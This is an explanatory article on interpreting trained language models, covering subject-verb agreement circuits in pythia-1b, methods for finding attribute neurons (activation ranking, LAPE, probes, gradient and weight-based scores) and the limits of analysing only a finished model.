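# What a trained language model can show on inspection: attribute neurons, probes and the limits of studying only the finished model

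## What does it mean to analyse a finished language model?

A language model is a program that predicts words from the words around them. Its developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts well. They don't write the rules it uses to predict or decide what any one number is for. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers do, and much of their work starts after training, when they run text through the finished model and look at what happens inside.

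Grammatical number is convenient to look for. An English present-tense verb has to match its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) uses this agreement as a stand-in for syntax more generally, because any number of words can separate the subject from its verb. Some of those words may be nouns of the opposite number, known as attractors. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the attractor is "cabinet", and a program that matched each verb to the nearest noun would write "is" instead of "are".

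### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. Pythia-1b is a small, open transformer with 16 layers and about a billion adjustable numbers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces how Pythia-1b handles subject-verb agreement. The paper illustrates the task with "The keys to the cabinet", but most of its test sentences use the same structure with people, as in "The guard near the doctors".

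The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are five. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers, so the sentence turns into five vectors side by side. Every layer then adds something to each of them. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule in one line:

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

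Here h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a is what the layer's attention heads add, and f is what its feed-forward part adds. The vector is a running total, usually called the residual stream.

Attention heads are the only part of the network that carries information from one position to another. Pythia-1b has eight per layer. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with "key" vectors from that position and earlier ones. It converts the matches into shares that sum to one, and uses the shares to mix a third set of vectors, the "values", into the current position. In our sentence, the model has to predict the verb from the last position, "cabinet", whose initial vector holds no information about the word "keys", so some head has to carry the plural information there. Yao and colleagues found that in the finished pythia-1b, head 7 of layer 13 (counting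 from zero) carries most of it.

The feed-forward part (also called an MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get 8,192 numbers, passes each through a fixed function that pushes most negative values towards zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 2,048 numbers. Each of the 8,192 intermediate values is the *activation* of one *neuron* on that input. The 16 layers contain 131,072 neurons in total. Ten of them, at the position of "keys" in layers 1 to 12, make up the first half of the small mechanism that Yao and colleagues isolated. Their activations are high on plural subjects, but about the same on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns. Eight more, in the last two layers at the position of "cabinet", influence the choice of verb. Some make the correct form more likely and others, oddly, make it less likely.

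Finally, the model multiplies the last position's vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It has succeeded if "are" gets a higher probability than "is". Yao and colleagues counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model also preferred "is" after "The key to the cabinet", and the finished pythia-1b met this standard for 94.8% of pairs.

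"Neuron" has no settled meaning. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) applies the word to rows and columns of the attention matrices as well as to feed-forward units, and Yao and colleagues use it once for the 2,048 coordinates of the running vector. A broad definition that covers most studies is one coordinate of a layer's output, though it is worth checking which layer a study means. A *representation* is the whole vector of activations that a layer produces for a word or a text.

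### What stays fixed and what changes

The numbers in the matrices are the *weights*, which are the same for every text. Activations exist only while the model is processing a text, and they differ from one text to the next.

A neuron in Gemma 2B, a model from Google, shows the two working together. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that neuron 2069 in the feed-forward part of layer 13 contributes heavily to agreement. Its output weights form a fixed vector that points towards plural verbs. Gemma's design allows activations to be negative as well as positive, and a negative activation turns the vector round. So on a sentence with a plural subject the neuron raises "are" and "were", and on a sentence with a singular subject the same weights raise "is" and "has". The sign depends on what an attention head has delivered from the subject.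 (That head, too, is head 7 of layer 13. The match with pythia-1b is a coincidence of numbering.)

A model's weights start as random numbers. A *seed* determines these numbers and the order of the training texts. Each training step takes a batch of text and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual words more probable. Training pythia-1b took 143,000 steps. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and the final checkpoint is the finished model.

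*Static analysis* means studying only the finished model, without its training history. It can include experiments, such as feeding the model carefully matched sentences, training a separate classifier on its representations, or overwriting an activation halfway through the computation to see how the output changes. These experiments are static as long as they use only the weights from the end of training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most interpretability research is of this kind. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that most studies of circuits, the sets of components that jointly produce a behaviour, look at a single model and often a single checkpoint.

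The alternative is to repeat the measurement on earlier checkpoints. At step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, pythia-1b already got 99.0% of the agreement pairs right, slightly more than it would at the end. But at that point two heads in layer 15 were carrying grammatical number, and head 7 of layer 13 was not yet doing so. By step 18,000 the layer-13 head had become the main carrier, and it remained so for the rest of training. Someone who examines only the finished model finds the later arrangement and can't tell that it replaced another.

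In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, the researcher Naomi Saphra objected to static analysis because researchers invent purposes for structures whose development they have never watched. She conceded that some simple claims need no observation of training, such as the claim that a certain neuron responds to a certain property, or that a model retains a certain kind of information in a form one can get at. She disputed how much people go on to conclude from these claims.

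### Five claims about grammatical number

A researcher who finds something related to number inside a finished model could make any of at least five claims about it.

1. The *response claim*: a certain neuron responds to grammatical number.
2. The *decodability claim*: number is decodable from the model's representations.
3. The *use claim*: the model uses this information when it chooses a verb.
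4. The *recurrence claim*: other training runs would produce the same thing.
5. The *origin claim*: training produced it because it helped.

Saphra's concession covers the response claim and the decodability claim. The list runs roughly from weak to strong, though these two don't strictly fit that order. If a single neuron separates plural from singular, number is decodable from its layer, but number can also be decodable from a layer where no single neuron separates them.

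A researcher supports the response claim by comparing the neuron's activations on sentences with known labels, preferably pairs that differ only in the number of the subject. The activations must differ reliably between the two groups, including on sentences that were not used to select the neuron. The choice of comparison also affects how the neuron should be described. Had Yao and colleagues compared only plural nouns with singular ones, they could have called their ten neurons "number neurons". But they also tested words that are not nouns and found that singular nouns leave these neurons at the same level as unrelated words do, so "plural detectors" is the better name.

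Testing the decodability claim requires a *probe*, a separate classifier that predicts number from the representation, and a baseline for it to beat. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, probed BERT, an older transformer that fills in hidden words. They measured how much of the uncertainty about number disappears when the probe is given the representation. For visible nouns and verbs, nearly all of it disappears at every layer, as expected, since a word like "keys" is already plural. The placeholder for a hidden verb has no number, so the probe gets no information from it at the input. That information rises steadily through the first seven layers, until little uncertainty is left, and it can only have come from the rest of the sentence.

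That still leaves open whether BERT uses the information, because, as Lasri and colleagues point out, a property must be extractable for the model to use it, but extractability does not show use. To show use, a researcher has to change the information inside the model and check that the choice of verb changes with it. When Lasri and colleagues erased the linearly decodable number information from the subject noun in BERT's earlier layers, agreement suffered. Erasing from the noun the directions that encode number in *verbs* did no harm, which suggests that the loss of number information caused the damage, rather than the intervention itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe in *Mechanistic?* that "mechanistic" interpretability, in its narrow technical sense, requires this kind of causal evidence, so a correlation between a neuron and a property is not enough.

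Yao and colleagues give figures for the same step in Pythia-1b. They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the right verb and the wrong one. In the intact model it averages 3.48, which makes the right verb typically about thirty times as probable. When they replaced the activations of the 18 neurons and the layer-13 head with their average values, the gap fell to 0.76. When they instead used the activations from the same sentence with the subject's number switched, the gap fell to −2.29, compared with −3.48 when the subject itself is switched. The wrong verb was now typically more probable. This is good evidence that the model uses these components for these sentences. Yao and colleagues do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism, and it failed on sentences with an adverb before the verb ("The guard near the doctors often"). *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026)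 takes a similar approach across languages, moving the output of one head at a time from one sentence into another.

It is easier to show that a model uses some information than to show that it doesn't, because a failed intervention can have more than one explanation. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), the subject's number became easier to decode after layer 7 of a transformer, but removing any one of the circuits tested did not lower subject-verb agreement by much. The model may not have used the decoded information. Or, as the paper suggests, several circuits may compute the number redundantly, so the remaining ones were enough when one was removed.

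All the evidence so far comes from one set of weights, which is not enough to support the recurrence claim. Testing that claim requires repeating the analysis on further training runs, at the very least with different seeds, and deciding what counts as the same finding. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect "head 7" to have the same role in another run. Yao and colleagues examined ten seeds of a smaller model, pythia-410m. All ten had learned agreement by step 2,000, with accuracies from 88.5% to 100%, and in all ten a handful of heads in the later layers carried the grammatical number, so the finding recurs at that level of description. The circuit's tendency to shrink over training was less consistent. In two of the ten runs, the number of neurons involved jumped back up late in training, at the points where the model's overall error had briefly spiked,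 so a researcher who studied only one of those two runs might have reached a different conclusion. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested a broader kind of recurrence and found a head with the same role in two further Gemma models, which differ in size or generation and not just in seed.

The origin claim is that the structure improved the model's predictions while it was forming, and that it formed because of this improvement. Checkpoints can show when a structure appeared and whether performance rose along with it, but this is only evidence about timing. Saphra argues in an essay in The Gradient that causal claims need interventions even when a researcher has watched the whole of training. To test the origin claim, researchers have to intervene on training itself. Barez and colleagues describe one way to do this, the forked run, in which researchers start several continuations from the same checkpoint,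 vary a single factor such as the order of the data, and compare the resulting models.

The layer-13 head in pythia-1b shows how easily one can go wrong without such evidence. The model was already getting its verbs right before this head mattered, so the switch to this head can't be explained by an inability to do agreement another way. Someone who studied only the finished model could easily conclude that training built the head to make agreement possible, because the head passes the tests of whether the model uses it. Yao and colleagues suggest that the scattered early circuit served as a scaffold for the sparser one, but they say they have not explained why the switch took place.

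## How is a neuron that responds to an attribute found?

The plural-detecting half of Yao and colleagues' circuit consists of ten neurons, out of more than a hundred thousand in pythia-1b. To support a claim that a neuron responds to an attribute, a researcher first has to find candidates like these. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes some searches that start from a neuron and look for the attribute it responds to, and others that start from an attribute and look for the neurons that match it. Searches that start from an attribute usually require labelled words, so they can find neurons only for attributes that someone has thought of labelling.

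### Sorting texts by activation

A researcher who starts from a neuron runs the model over a large collection of text, records the neuron's activation at every token, and reads the passages where the activation was highest. Sajjad and colleagues describe an early study in which Kádár and colleagues took the top 20 five-word passages for each neuron and worked out by hand what the passages had in common.

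A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 2.1 on "walked", 1.8 on "jumped", 2.4 on "asked" and 0.3 on "went", all past-tense verbs. On four other words, its activation is 0.2 on "table", 0.1 on "green", 1.9 on "hundred" and 0.0 on "of". Someone who looks only at the two words with the highest activations, "asked" and "walked", will guess that the neuron responds to past tense. The word with the third-highest activation, "hundred", suggests that it responds to words ending in "-ed", and the low value for "went" also fits that guess.

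The mistake is easier to make with real text. Most English words ending in "-ed" are past-tense verbs or participles, so the top twenty passages could easily contain nothing else, and "went" would be far down the list where nobody looks. The top passages show what activates a neuron most strongly, but they give little information about its moderate activations or about words that should activate it and don't.

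Sajjad and colleagues add that the reading is subjective, too laborious for a whole network, and unreliable for neurons with several roles. Language models can now do the reading, though their descriptions have problems too. A neuron may also respond to something that never occurs in the collection. Poerner and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by generating texts that maximise a neuron's activation. Na and colleagues built test sentences around a candidate phrase, but the sentences were often ungrammatical, and a neuron that activated on them might have been responding to repetition.

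### Scoring one neuron against labels

With labelled words, a researcher can treat the neuron as a classifier with a single input. The simplest version counts a word as past tense if the neuron's activation is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, our neuron classifies seven of the eight words correctly, and at 1.0 it classifies six correctly. Since 0.25 was the best choice for these particular words, the accuracy needs to be checked on others.

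*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) adapts a related score, intersection over union, from work on images. This is the number of words that are both above the threshold and past tense, divided by the number that are either. Our neuron scores 4/5 at the lower threshold and 3/5 at the higher one. *Average precision* needs no threshold. We rank the words from highest activation to lowest and, at each past-tense verb, calculate what share of the words so far are past-tense verbs. Average precision is the mean of these shares, which here are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, giving about 0.89.

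Other scores use only the mean activation of each class. Our neuron's means are 1.65 for past-tense verbs and 0.55 for other words, a difference of 1.10. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, rank neurons by the absolute value of this difference and call the method Probeless because it trains no classifier. For attributes with more than two values, they sum the absolute differences between all pairs of means. Fan and colleagues write the formula without the absolute value. Taken literally, their version ranks a neuron at the bottom if it is much less active on past-tense verbs than on other words, although it may separate the classes just as well.

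The *neuron selectivity index* divides the difference by the sum:

(m1 − m2) / (m1 + m2)

Here m1 is the mean activation on the preferred class and m2 the mean activation on the rest. For our neuron the index is 1.10/2.20, or 0.50. If activations can't be negative, the index runs from 0, for a neuron with equal means, to 1, for a neuron that activates only on its preferred class.

The scores react differently to changes that have little to do with past tense:

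| Score | The eight words | All activations × 10 | All activations + 10 | Ten times as many other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold accuracy | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Average precision | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Mean difference | 1.10 | 11.0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Neuron selectivity index | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The mean difference favours neurons with large activations, whether or not the classes overlap. The index corrects for this, but it depends on where zero lies and breaks down when activations can be negative, as in Gemma. For example, class means of 0.5 and −0.4 give an index of 9. The last column gives the scores when each of the other words is repeated ten times, so that past-tense verbs are rare, as they are in ordinary text. Accuracy rises to 0.95, but a classifier that never answers "past tense" would get 0.91. Average precision falls because ten copies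 of "hundred" now rank above "jumped" and "went". Average precision also uses only the order of the words. If the activation on "went" rose from 0.3 to 1.7, the neuron would respond to all four verbs, but the score would stay at 0.89.

The four numbers can't show that the neuron may be responding to spelling. A researcher can only find that out by choosing the comparison words well, with plenty of irregular verbs on one side and words like "hundred" on the other. A neuron can also score well by luck. If its activations had nothing to do with tense, it would still have a one in 70 chance of ranking all four verbs above all four other words. Among the 131,072 neurons of pythia-1b, about 1,900 would do so by chance. Eight words are far too few, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever someone picks the best of many neurons and reports its score on the words used to pick it.

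### Activation probabilities across languages

Language is an attribute with many values, and *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a score for it, *language activation probability entropy* or LAPE. The researcher runs text in several languages through the model and records, for each neuron and language, the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero. Dividing these shares by their sum gives numbers p′(k), one for each language k, that add up to one. The score is their entropy:

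LAPE = −Σ p′(k) log p′(k)

Entropy is low when a few languages account for most of the total. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and on 5% of tokens in each of three other languages. The normalised shares are 0.80 for French and 0.067 for each of the others, so the entropy is 0.72 (with natural logarithms). A neuron that is equally active in all four languages has an entropy of 1.39.

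A neuron that is active a thousand times less often, but in the same proportions, also scores 0.72, so the method needs an activity threshold. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one to discard inactive neurons that trivially reach a low entropy. Even with a threshold, a neuron that is equally active in two of the four languages and inactive in the others scores 0.69, which makes it slightly more "specific" than the neuron that prefers French by twelve to one. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) confirms that neurons shared by several languages still count as specific to them if their score is low.

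The same paper reports that the original method set the activity threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement* selects from the lowest 5%. Such a rule will nearly always return some neurons, so finding some is weak evidence that a model has specialised ones. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) calls the selected neurons "language-associated", which seems a better name. For example, if Russian is the only language in the collection written in Cyrillic, a neuron that responds to Cyrillic letters will look like a neuron for Russian.

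LAPE also doesn't measure how large an activation is, and it treats all negative values alike. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) object that negative activations can carry information too. They also doubt that activation probabilities suit an attribute like culture, which, unlike language, doesn't show in every token of a text.

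*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) tests LAPE on programming languages. The researchers used it to pick neurons for each language in Llama-3.1-8B, set those neurons to zero, and had the model write programs. Zeroing the neurons picked for JavaScript raised the success rate on JavaScript from 40.9% to 47.1%. Zeroing those picked for Python lowered the success rate on Python from 46.3% to 42.8%, but lowered JavaScript much further, to 26.0%. This is a harsh test, because LAPE was designed for natural languages and, as Yin and colleagues point out, programming languages share many of their constructs. Still, a neuron can be active mostly on one language without the model depending on it for that language.

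### Ranking neurons with a probe

All the scores so far treat each neuron separately. A probe can combine many neurons, and researchers can then use its internals to rank them.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, Linguistic Correlation Analysis. They worked with recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another and were common before transformers, and their neurons are coordinates of the network's hidden state. The first step is to record the vector of activations z for each labelled word. Next they train a linear classifier to predict the label from z, with a weight for every pair of neuron and label. Training minimises

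−Σ log P(correct label | z) + λ1 Σ |θ| + λ2 Σ θ²

where θ stands for the weights. The first term rewards correct predictions, and the other two penalise large weights. Finally, for each label, they sort the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. They take the neurons that make up a small percentage of the total weight and raise the percentage step by step. The order in which neurons enter is the ranking.

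The two penalties treat duplicated information differently. If two neurons have identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on the pair, the λ2 penalty is 2² = 4 when one neuron has all the weight and 1² + 1² = 2 when they share it equally, so it favours sharing. The λ1 penalty is 2 either way. But if one neuron is slightly more useful, the λ1 penalty tends to put all the weight on it, and the near-duplicate drops out of the ranking. Using both penalties is a compromise. With λ1 and λ2 set to 0.00001, Dalvi and colleagues got 93.4% accuracy on English parts of speech, compared with 94.0% without penalties. With λ1 at 0.001, accuracy was about 83%.

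A neuron can have a large weight without responding strongly to the attribute. If its activations are ten times smaller than another neuron's, it needs ten times the weight to have the same influence, which is why Sajjad and colleagues suggest putting all neurons on a common scale first. A more basic problem is that a probe may use a neuron that doesn't respond to the attribute at all. Suppose neuron A's activation is the sum of a tense signal and the word's position in the sentence, and neuron B's activation is just the position. B has the same average on past-tense verbs as on other words, so any score computed for one neuron at a time will be low for B. But subtracting B from A leaves exactly the tense signal, so a good linear probe will give B a weight as large as A's, with the opposite sign, and B will rank near the top of a list of "past-tense neurons".

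Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, prefer to rank neurons by how well a probe performs with them rather than by the probe's weights, which depend on how correlated the neurons are, how much they vary, and how strong the penalties are. The obvious greedy procedure is to try every neuron alone, keep the best, then try each remaining neuron alongside it, and so on. Choosing 50 of the 768 neurons in a BERT layer this way would take around 38,400 training runs per attribute.

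Their solution is a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of the attribute, such as past or present, they fit a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the representations of the words that have it. This gives a mean for every neuron and a covariance for every pair. Bayes' rule turns the curves into a classifier:

P(v | h) = p(h | v) P(v) / Σ p(h | v′) P(v′)

To test a subset of neurons, one keeps only their entries in the means and covariances. At each step, the greedy search adds the neuron that most improves predictions on held-out words. On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough to recover most of the information the probe could detect.

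Greedy selection can miss a pair of neurons that are useful only together. A bigger problem is that the Gaussian probe assumes activations follow a bell curve, and they often don't. Adding a neuron can never reduce the true information about an attribute, but the probe's estimate started to fall after a certain number of neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore report the highest estimate from any subset tried so far, which is still a valid lower bound. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found the same decline and proposed probes without the Gaussian assumption, which did far better on larger subsets.

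### When the probe is better than the ranking

There is no list of correct answers against which to check a ranking of neurons, so the usual test gives a probe only the top neurons and measures its accuracy. Fan and colleagues show that high accuracy on this test proves little about whether the ranking is right. For parts of speech in BERT, a linear classifier with the top 30 neurons had an accuracy of 91% to 95%, depending on the ranking. With 30 neurons chosen at random it had 81%, and with 100 random neurons 92%.

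Fan and colleagues instead compare the rankings with one another and treat agreement as a sign of quality. Probeless and Linguistic Correlation Analysis shared up to 66% of their top neurons, while random selections overlapped with the others by less than 3%. Intersection over union and Probeless shared at most 30%, even though both work directly from activations. Agreement between different methods is some evidence of quality, but they can all make the same mistake. For example, all of them would pick out our "-ed" neuron if the labelled words included few irregular verbs. Fan and colleagues also warn that several similar methods could outvote a better one.

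Antverg and Belinkov separated the two parts of the usual test, the ranking of neurons and the probe. They compared three rankings: Linguistic Correlation Analysis (which they call Linear), the Gaussian method, and their own Probeless. Their main model was multilingual BERT, and they repeated most of the work on a similar model, XLM-R. The neurons here are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output (the running vector), not feed-forward neurons like those of pythia-1b. Nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers (2, 7 and 12) gave 156 combinations, since not every language has every attribute. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, then tested all seven rankings with both the linear and the Gaussian probe.

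Earlier studies had tested each ranking with the probe that produced it. A good result could therefore have come from a good ranking or from a probe that performed well even with poor neurons. Testing each probe with each ranking separates these explanations. In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some, the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or even with a ranking's worst ones, than the linear probe did with the best neurons from its own ranking. In others, the Gaussian probe with its own ranking did worse than the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking.

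Memorisation explains much of the Gaussian probe's success. Antverg and Belinkov measured each probe's accuracy on a control task, in which every word has a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the words. *Probe selectivity*, which is unrelated to the neuron selectivity index, is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control task. When the probes used more than a certain number of neurons, probe selectivity was lower for the Gaussian probe in every combination. The Gaussian probe failed on attributes whose informative neurons don't follow a bell curve, where its accuracy was sometimes lower than that of always guessing the most common label.

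A fair comparison of the rankings requires using the same probe for all of them. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when few neurons were used, but its own ranking was better with more neurons. Probeless was usually somewhat worse than both. All three rankings were at least sensible, since each did better than the same ranking reversed.

### Neurons that encode and neurons that matter

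All of this concerns information that a probe can extract, which the model may not use. For their second test, Antverg and Belinkov dropped the probes, changed the top neurons of each ranking, and looked at which word the model then produced. They did this for English, Spanish and French.

Setting neurons to zero was uninformative. In most cases, the output did not change until about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, were set to zero. The errors that then appeared were mostly common words or stray punctuation, regardless of which ranking was used to choose the neurons.

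So they pushed the neurons from one value of the attribute towards another. If q(z) is the mean representation of words with the present value z, and q(z′) the mean for the value they want, each selected neuron changes according to

new h = h + α (q(z′) − q(z))

with α at 8 for the top neuron and falling to 0 for the lowest. They counted an error as the right kind if the word stayed the same apart from the attribute: "makes" should become "made", and not "make" or "prepared". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons from the Probeless ranking changed 49% of the words, and 37% of all words changed in the right way. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed 1% of the words, none of them in the right way.

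By this measure, the order of the rankings was reversed. Probeless produced the highest share of correct changes in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, usually with fewer neurons. The Gaussian ranking, which was very good at picking small sets of neurons for a probe, never came first. For grammatical number in Spanish at layer 12, the shares were 40% for Probeless, 23% for Linear and 16% for Gaussian. On XLM-R, Linear and Probeless were roughly level, with Gaussian behind.

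Antverg and Belinkov conclude, on good evidence, that the neurons that encode an attribute overlap with those the model uses for it, but are not the same. Their finding that Probeless performs best is less secure, because the test favours it. Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences between class means, and the intervention shifts each neuron's activation in proportion to that difference, so with an equal number of neurons, the shifts are largest for Probeless. The shifts are also very large relative to normal activations. In our invented neuron the class means are 1.10 apart, so with α at 8 the activation on "walked" would go from 2.1 to −6.7, although its values on the eight words all lie between 0 and 2.4. A model's output after such a large shift may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text.

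### Scoring a neuron by its effect on the answer

Gradient attribution includes the effect on the output in the score itself. The inputs are a prompt x, the correct answer y and the model's probability for that answer. The gradient shows how fast this probability changes when a neuron's activation n changes slightly, and the score multiplies the two:

s = n × ∂P(y | x)/∂n

Yamamoto and colleagues derive this as an approximation to an ablation. If the probability changed linearly as n fell to zero, the total change would be exactly the slope times n. Zeroing the neurons individually would take one run per neuron, whereas one forward and backward pass gives the gradients for all of them.

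The approximation fails where the curve relating probability to activation bends. Suppose the probability of the answer follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−n)), where n is the activation, and n is 6. The model gives the answer a probability of 99.8%, and zeroing the neuron would lower it to 50%. But the curve is nearly flat at 6, so the score is only 0.015 instead of 0.50. Neurons behind a model's most confident answers can therefore look unimportant. *Integrated gradients*, a method that Dai and colleagues applied to factual knowledge, reduces the problem by averaging the slope as the activation rises from zero to its actual value.

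A high score also doesn't show what the neuron responds to. It may help with the answer because it responds to the attribute or because it responds to multiple-choice questions in general. To find neurons for cultural knowledge, Yamamoto and colleagues therefore subtract from each neuron's score its score on prompts that contain only the answer options. They then exclude neurons that score highly on a reading exercise whose answer is the name of a country, since those may respond only to country names. The result depends heavily on how well such control sets cover the other things a neuron might respond to, much as the mean difference depends on the comparison words.

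After disappointing results with LAPE, Yin and colleagues use a similar score for programming languages. They multiply the absolute activation by the absolute gradient of the prediction error, average over code in one language, and require the highest score to be at least 1.5 times the second highest. Because the score uses absolute values, a neuron that makes the correct code less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely.

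### Reading a neuron from its weights

One can also learn something about a feed-forward neuron without running the model. Call its output weights v and its activation m, and let e be a word's vector in the output matrix, or vocabulary matrix. If one ignores the layers in between, the neuron changes that word's score by

m × (e · v)

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, point out that e · v doesn't depend on the text. Multiplying the vocabulary matrix by v gives one number per word, and sorting these numbers shows which words the neuron promotes when it is active. An increase of 0.7 in a word's score roughly doubles its probability relative to words whose scores stay the same.

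To test whether such lists mean anything, Geva and colleagues took ten neurons from each layer of two models and gave graduate students the top 30 words for each neuron. The students looked for patterns shared by at least four words, such as mammals or past-tense verbs. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, 55% of the top words fitted a pattern, compared with 23% for random vectors with similar statistics. In the small version of GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The lists are therefore more meaningful than chance would produce, though most of the top words in GPT-2 fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think the students missed some patterns because they saw the words without context.

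*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to a neuron's input weights, which determine when it activates. Multiplying these weights by the vocabulary matrix shows which words' vectors would activate the neuron most. This is closer to showing what the neuron responds to, but it assumes the running vector still resembles word vectors at that layer. It also ignores biases and the normalisation steps between layers, and it requires the model to compute its word scores with a single matrix. GPT-2 does this, but BERT has an extra non-linear step before its output.

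The full set of word scores can reveal more than the highest scores alone. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses the shape of their distribution to sort neurons into families. A *prediction neuron* strongly raises the scores of a few words and barely changes the rest. One example promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A *suppression neuron* strongly lowers the scores of a few words, such as tokens containing an opening bracket. A *partition neuron* raises the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers those of another, for example tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't.

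The weights don't include the activation, whose sign decides whether neuron 2069 in Gemma 2B promotes plural or singular verbs. A neuron may also act through later layers. The plural detectors in pythia-1b can only influence the verb through attention, so the words they promote directly needn't include any verb. *Universal Neurons* describes an extreme case, the *entropy neurons*. Their output weights are unusually large but almost perpendicular to the vocabulary vectors, so e · v is close to zero for nearly every word, and a list of promoted words would make these neurons seem to have no effect.

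## Which attributes have been tied to single neurons?

The best-known examples come from recurrent networks. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stores information about earlier text in a vector called the cell state, which it updates at every step. In the first studies below, a neuron is one coordinate of that vector.

### Quotation marks, sentiment and number

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) examined LSTMs that predict text character by character. It found neurons that track the length of the current line, and others that track quotation marks and brackets. A model needs such information to close a quotation that opened a hundred characters earlier. The paper also compared LSTMs with n-gram models, which use only a fixed number of preceding characters, and traced the LSTMs' advantage to long-range structure of this kind. This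 suggests that LSTMs use the information, but not that they get it from these neurons. Sajjad and colleagues classify the study as visualisation, which does not connect a neuron to the model's predictions.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 neurons on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They wanted a good representation for sentiment analysis and were not looking for a special neuron. They ran labelled reviews through the finished model and trained a linear classifier on its final cell state, using an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. In OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the researchers recall noticing that the classifier used surprisingly few neurons. One of them separated positive from negative reviews almost by itself.

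A threshold on this neuron correctly classified 92.30% of the test reviews in a set of IMDB film reviews. A classifier using all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88%, which is only about one in thirteen fewer errors. The single neuron also beat a strong classifier based on short word sequences (91.87%), but not the best system of the time (94.09%). Within a review, the neuron's activation rose and fell with the sentiment of the passage.

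Radford and colleagues inferred that this one number contains almost everything the model retains about sentiment. Even if they are right, the other neurons may contain much of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing the neuron made little difference to a sentiment classifier and could even improve it. A classifier with 100 random neurons did better than one with the sentiment neuron. Information about sentiment was therefore available from many neurons, and the sentiment neuron summarized it unusually well.

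Donnelly and Roegiest also used adversarial examples to show that the representation is particularly sensitive to the end of the text. Radford and colleagues had already noticed that, on longer reviews, the model seemed to rely mostly on the last few sentences. It could easily misclassify a long negative review that ends with a compliment.

A classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the language model uses the neuron when it writes. Radford and colleagues tested this more directly by holding the neuron at 1 or −1 while the model generated reviews. The printed samples are mostly praise when the neuron is held at 1 and all contain complaints when it is held at −1, though some of the latter also contain positive sentences such as "Great little item." The researchers think this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They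 printed only a handful of samples and did not try removing the neuron. Setting the neuron can therefore change the output's sentiment, but we don't know how much the model's ordinary writing depends on it.

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the model represents sentiment so neatly. They suggest, but did not test, that sentiment helps to predict the text of a review and that the LSTM's gates, which act on each coordinate separately, may make the model more likely to use single coordinates.

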